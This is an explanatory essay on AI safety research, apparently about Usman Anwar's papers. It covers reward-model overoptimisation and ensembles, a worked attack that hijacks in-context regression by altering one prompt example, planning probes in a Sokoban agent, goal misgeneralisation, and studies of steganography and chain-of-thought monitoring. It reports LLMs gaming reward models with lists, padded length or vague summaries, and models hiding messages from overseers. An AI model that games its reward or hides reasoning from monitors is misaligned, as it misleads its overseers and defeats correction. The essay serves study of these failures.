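In best-of-n sampling with the 44-million-parameter models, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over the average single reward model, and by about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. (The abstract gives "up to 70%".) These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's scale has no natural zero, so the shape of the curves is more informative. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

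With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not remove it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 for moving away from the original LLM prevented it without a noticeable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which greatly reduced performance. The gains also held for larger reward models and different amounts of data, but using more than four members added little benefit.

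### Errors that every member shares

The example with answers A and B depends on one model not overrating A. If the third model had also overrated A, at 8, all three rules would have chosen A. Reward models that start from the same network and learn from the same data may well make the same mistakes.

Two months after the ensembles paper came out, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this at Google in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), mostly with human preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes and finetuned each one five times. This let them compare ensembles whose models were pretrained separately with ensembles whose models, like those in Coste's, differed only in finetuning.

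Using an ensemble of reward models helped, and it helped more when the models differed in pretraining rather than only in finetuning. On a summarisation task with the largest of these models, answers chosen by a single reward model beat the original LLM's answers 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in finetuning and 90% for those whose members differed in pretraining.

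But even the more varied ensembles failed to prevent some bad habits. When an LLM was trained to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length and contained more text copied from the source. When the training target was factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so there was no disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues said they drew "more negative conclusions" than Coste and Anwar had.

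*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) supports the objection. In its experiments, an LLM trained on the verdicts of several evaluator models became more accurate on school mathematics problems at first, then less accurate while the evaluators' scores kept rising. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother than using one, but accuracy collapsed late in training in both cases.

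Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the mathematics. If J judges have errors of equal variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the error in their mean score is

σ² (1/J + ρ (J − 1)/J)

Five judges cut the variance to a fifth of a single judge's if their errors are independent, but only to 60% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, no number of judges could bring it below half. In one test on real models, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

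They also prove that no method can detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone. If every judge overrates long answers by the same amount, the scores look exactly as they would if long answers were better. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a check against known correct answers, or an assumption about how the judges err. This seriously limits the uncertainty-weighted rule, which can penalise only disagreement between judges.

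On mathematics problems, Afrin and Shihab found that five judges together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often, on average, than single judges did. Neither the worst-case rule nor an uncertainty penalty did detectably better than the plain mean. Eisenstein's group had also found that the mean was best or nearly best in most comparisons. This doesn't refute the 2023 result, because the cautious rules had their clearest advantage with noisy labels and thousands of candidate answers. The 2026 test used at most 32 answers per problem, from a small LLM that got only 3% of them right. Still, having judges that differ now looks more important than the choice of rule for combining their scores.

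Coste and Anwar considered ensembles to need relatively little computation because their members share a pretrained model, but that sharing also limits how much the members differ. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) shares even more by using one network with three output layers, which saves computation but probably makes the errors even more alike. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) continues the work on the cautious approach by building the reward models' uncertainty directly into the training of the LLM.

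### The survey of learning from human feedback

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey that Stephen Casper and many co-authors posted in July 2023, covers overoptimisation among other problems, which it divides into three groups. Some come from the human feedback, since people make mistakes and disagree. Others come from the reward model, which may be wrong even when trained on good feedback. The rest concern the policy, the system trained against the reward model, which can behave badly in new situations even if the reward was right.

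Ensembles address part of the second group and can reduce the effect of random mistakes in the first. They help much less with mistakes that most annotators make, because every reward model will learn them. LLM judges have since made feedback cheaper, but the 2026 results show that they have not eliminated shared errors.

Anwar had a much smaller role in the survey than in the 2024 agenda. His name comes after the first ten in the author list, but the survey is his only entry on the Future of Life Institute's list of fellowship results. The ensembles paper is not listed, although it also appeared during the award. Of the 15 papers listed, 11 come from the lab of one fellow, Zhijing Jin.

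## Research on how trained models learn, plan and generalise

Anwar's work on constraints and reward models was about telling a system what people want. Three later papers, all with Krueger, are about what a system has actually learned. They cover how transformers learn from a prompt, whether a game-playing agent plans ahead, and why an agent might pursue the wrong goal in a new situation. The systems are tiny compared with LLMs, so the researchers could test their explanations much more thoroughly.

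### Hijacking in-context learning

The 2024 agenda left open whether transformers learn in context by running a standard fitting algorithm. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues tested this idea in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) by tampering with the examples in the prompt.

Their toy task is linear regression, the agenda's standard test case. Each prompt contains 40 example pairs (x, y), where x is a list of 20 numbers and y = w·x. The hidden weights w change from prompt to prompt.

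The simplest network they studied is a transformer with one layer and no nonlinear step in its attention. Spencer Frei, one of the co-authors, had already helped to work out what such a network learns, in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023). With M pairs in the prompt, its prediction for a new input x is

ŷ = (1/M) (Σ yᵢ xᵢ)ᵀ W x

where training sets the matrix W. Apart from the adjustment by W, this is what one step of gradient descent gives when it starts from w = 0. Johannes von Oswald, another co-author, had found an almost perfect match between the two in the experiments of *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022).

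In one dimension, with W equal to 1, the prediction at x = 1 is the average of the products x·y. Three pairs (1, 2) give 2, which is right for the rule y = 2x. If an attacker changes one pair to (1, 26), the products are 2, 2 and 26, and the prediction becomes 10. The attacker can get any prediction t by setting that one label to 3t − 4, because the formula doesn't discard outliers. Anwar and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in the full task, at every stage of training, and that the attacker can succeed by changing only the x or only the y of one pair.

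Attacks can also show which algorithm a network is running, because two algorithms that agree on normal prompts can give different answers on an altered one. If the attacker instead changes the pair to (13, 2), the products are again 2, 2 and 26, so the averaging formula again gives 10. Ordinary least squares, the standard method of fitting a line, divides the sum of x·y by the sum of x², which gives 30/171, or about 0.18. On the original pairs, both methods give 2.

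The researchers next trained transformers on the task, using the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Attacks derived from the formula caused large errors in these models but did not produce the chosen prediction, which suggests that the models do not run a single step of gradient descent. An attacker who could see the weights and adjust the examples gradually could still hijack the models easily, usually by changing only one x or several y values. Deeper models were no more robust. Longer prompts made the models more robust if the attacker changed a fixed number of examples, but not if the attacker changed a fixed share of them.

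Adversarial training, which includes attacked prompts in the training data, made the models much more robust. Models trained against three altered examples also became much more robust against seven. Training against attacks on y moderately reduced normal accuracy, while training against attacks on x reduced it very little. Adding 100,000 steps of adversarial training to a finished model worked about as well as using it from the start. Anwar and his co-authors found the result surprising because statisticians have struggled to design efficient regression methods that resist such tampering. The tests covered particular attacks and don't guarantee robustness to others. Still, the results imply that these models had learned something other than plain least squares or one step of gradient descent, since both are easy to hijack.

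### Do transformers run a standard algorithm?

Anwar and colleagues also tested whether attacks designed for one model worked on another. The attacks transferred well between small transformers, with three or six layers, but progressively worse between larger ones, even when the two models differed only in their random starting weights. The authors suggest that such models may learn different algorithms for the same task.

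This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence is indirect. Attacks that aim at a specific output rarely transfer between image classifiers either. Two networks could run nearly the same algorithm and still behave differently on inputs far from their training data, and attackers look for those differences.

Attacks also transferred poorly between transformers and least squares. When the researchers built an attack against a transformer, least squares gave a very different prediction on the same altered prompt. Attacks built against least squares led to similar predictions from only some transformers. The disagreement grew as the attacker's target moved further from a normal answer.

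The claim that transformers run a standard fitting algorithm holds for the one-layer linear model. For the GPT-2 models, least squares may describe the predictions well on ordinary prompts, but it doesn't on unusual ones. That is a serious gap for safety, where unusual prompts matter most. If retraining the same design can produce a different algorithm, a careful study of one model may not apply to its successor.

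Later papers have not settled which method trained transformers use to learn from examples in a prompt, and even in toy problems the answer depends on the details of the network. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) repeats the proof that linear attention can reproduce a step of gradient descent, but warns against using it to explain how practical transformers behave. *Ordinary Least Squares is a Special Case of Transformer* (2026) reports a linear transformer that converged on least squares in training, but only after its weights had been constrained to a form derived from that method. In the small regression problem of *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026), gradient descent needed four steps to do about as well as a direct solution, and the transformer seemed too simple to carry out four.

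### Plans inside a puzzle-playing agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush, Stephen Chung, Anwar and colleagues looked for planning in an agent that nobody had designed to plan. Bush was the first author, followed by Chung and Anwar, who contributed equally. The paper was an oral presentation at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations.

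The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle where it must push four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid with walls. It can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless move can make the puzzle impossible. The agent is "model-free", meaning that its designers gave it neither a simulator of the game nor a search procedure. It has three layers, which it runs three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. Earlier researchers had found that agents of this type solve more puzzles if they have extra time before moving. This looks like planning but could also come from complicated rules of thumb.

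Bush and colleagues define an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. This is looser than the usual definition, which requires the agent to consult an explicit model of the world.

They first looked for the plans with linear probes. In each layer, the network stores 32 numbers for every square of the grid. A probe takes weighted sums of those numbers to predict which way the agent will next push a box off that square: up, down, left, right or never. Other probes predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others.

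The researchers scored the probes with F1, which combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of real cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1. Probes on the middle layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four push directions. Probes that saw only the contents of the square scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. A single square reveals almost nothing about the puzzle, so a fairer comparison gives both kinds of probe a 3 × 3 patch. In that comparison, probes on the network's activations scored about 0.93 and probes on the raw board scored about 0.41.

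A high probe score shows that a network contains some information in a form that is easy to read, but not that the network uses it. The probe could even have computed the answer itself, although that is unlikely here, since each single-square probe has only 160 weights. A low score is also ambiguous. The researchers tried to predict the agent's action one to ten moves ahead from a whole layer at once, and did only slightly better than with the raw board. They count this as falsifying the hypothesis that the agent stores its plan as a list of moves, which seems a little strong, because the list could be there in a form that a linear probe can't read.

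The researchers also used the probes to watch plans form. When they made the agent wait for five moves, giving it 15 extra ticks, the decoded plans became steadily more accurate. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In one puzzle, the agent first planned to push a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent's way. A few ticks later, the agent had switched to a longer route that worked. Examples like this are the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. They are persuasive, but they come from hand-made levels and involve some interpretation.

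The evidence that plans steer action is stronger. The researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Normally the agent takes the short one. They then changed the network's numbers g at particular squares by adding the probe's weights w for a given prediction:

g ← g + w

They added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An attempt counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random weights of similar size.

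| Layer | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random weights varied a lot between sets of weights, so the first-layer result for boxes is only moderately convincing. The other results are hard to explain unless the agent acts on what the probes read. The decoded plans also changed to show the agent following the long route. During training, the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time in the same period that these plans became readable, which is further evidence that it acts on them.

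The paper also has some evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man. Whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment is still an open question. The layout of the network in this study matched the grid, which probably made its plans unusually easy to find. But the result is relevant to Krueger's question of whether systems could become more like agents than their designers intended.

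### Pursuing the wrong goal in new situations

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies how a system can come to pursue the wrong goal even when the reward is correct, a failure that is more dangerous in a system that plans well. Karim Abdel Sadek and Matthew Farrugia-Roberts contributed equally, and Anwar is the third of seven authors. Of Anwar's papers, it is the closest to "distribution generalization", one of the three topics of his 2022 award.

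In the paper's main example, a mouse gets a reward for finding cheese in a maze. During training the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so the mouse can do well by learning either "go to the cheese" or "go to the corner". If it learns the second, it will run skilfully to the corner even when the cheese is somewhere else. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

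Standard training maximises average reward. Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of the training mazes, and the most a mouse can earn in a maze is 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training is never perfect, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best possible average reward, it may produce this mouse. The authors prove that such a solution exists whenever mazes with the cheese outside the corner are rare enough, but they don't prove that training will find it.

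Their alternative is to minimise the worst-case regret. Regret is the gap between the best possible reward in a maze and what the agent actually earns:

regret = best possible reward − reward earned

An adversary chooses the mazes where the agent, a mouse, has the highest regret, and the mouse trains on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is zero when the cheese is in the corner and high when it isn't, so the adversary keeps moving the cheese until the mouse learns to follow it. Regret is also zero in impossible mazes, where every mouse earns nothing, so the adversary doesn't select them. An adversary that selected mazes for low reward could keep choosing impossible ones.

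The proof relies on the agent seeing which maze it is in, so some policy is optimal in every maze and has a worst-case regret of zero. If training finds a policy whose worst-case regret is at most a small amount ε, its average regret over any mixture of the mazes is also at most ε. This guarantee covers new mixtures of the mazes the adversary can choose from, but not mazes outside that set.

In experiments with the cheese maze, standard training failed until mazes that separated the goals made up about 10% of the total, while all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%. The most advanced method, which could edit mazes and had access to the best possible reward in each, did well in all three test environments even when only one maze in 100,000 separated the goals.

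Developers rarely know the best possible reward, so they have to estimate it, for instance from the best result so far. In a harder game with keys and chests, the agent seldom did well in the mazes that mattered, so the estimates there were too low and the adversary overlooked those mazes. The same maze-editing method then did worse than standard training.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope that the approach will improve as AI does, because a more capable adversary should be better at finding revealing situations. This hope depends on their assumption that the reward is reliable in those situations. The work on reward model ensembles gives reason to doubt that assumption for LLMs, whose reward models can be wrong in unusual cases.

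### From the 2022 topics to monitoring

In 2022, Anwar was mostly interested in communication from people to machines. The Future of Life Institute's *Usman Anwar* page mentions conveying rich preferences to AI agents, including when several agents plan together or when the preferences change over time. The constraint papers and the reward model work fit this description. None of his selected publications is about impact regularizers, the second topic of the award.

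The two newest papers on that list, both from 2026, are about monitoring LLMs. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* addresses how an overseer could tell that a model is hiding messages in its text, and proposes a general definition of hidden communication. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* examines when a model's written reasoning is a useful guide to its behaviour, describes how monitoring fails, and proposes a way to make it more reliable.

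In the 2022 proposal, the machine was to infer rules by observing human demonstrators, while in the 2026 papers people, or other models acting for them, observe the machine. This change began before 2026, since the planning study had already tried to infer an agent's intentions before the agent acted.
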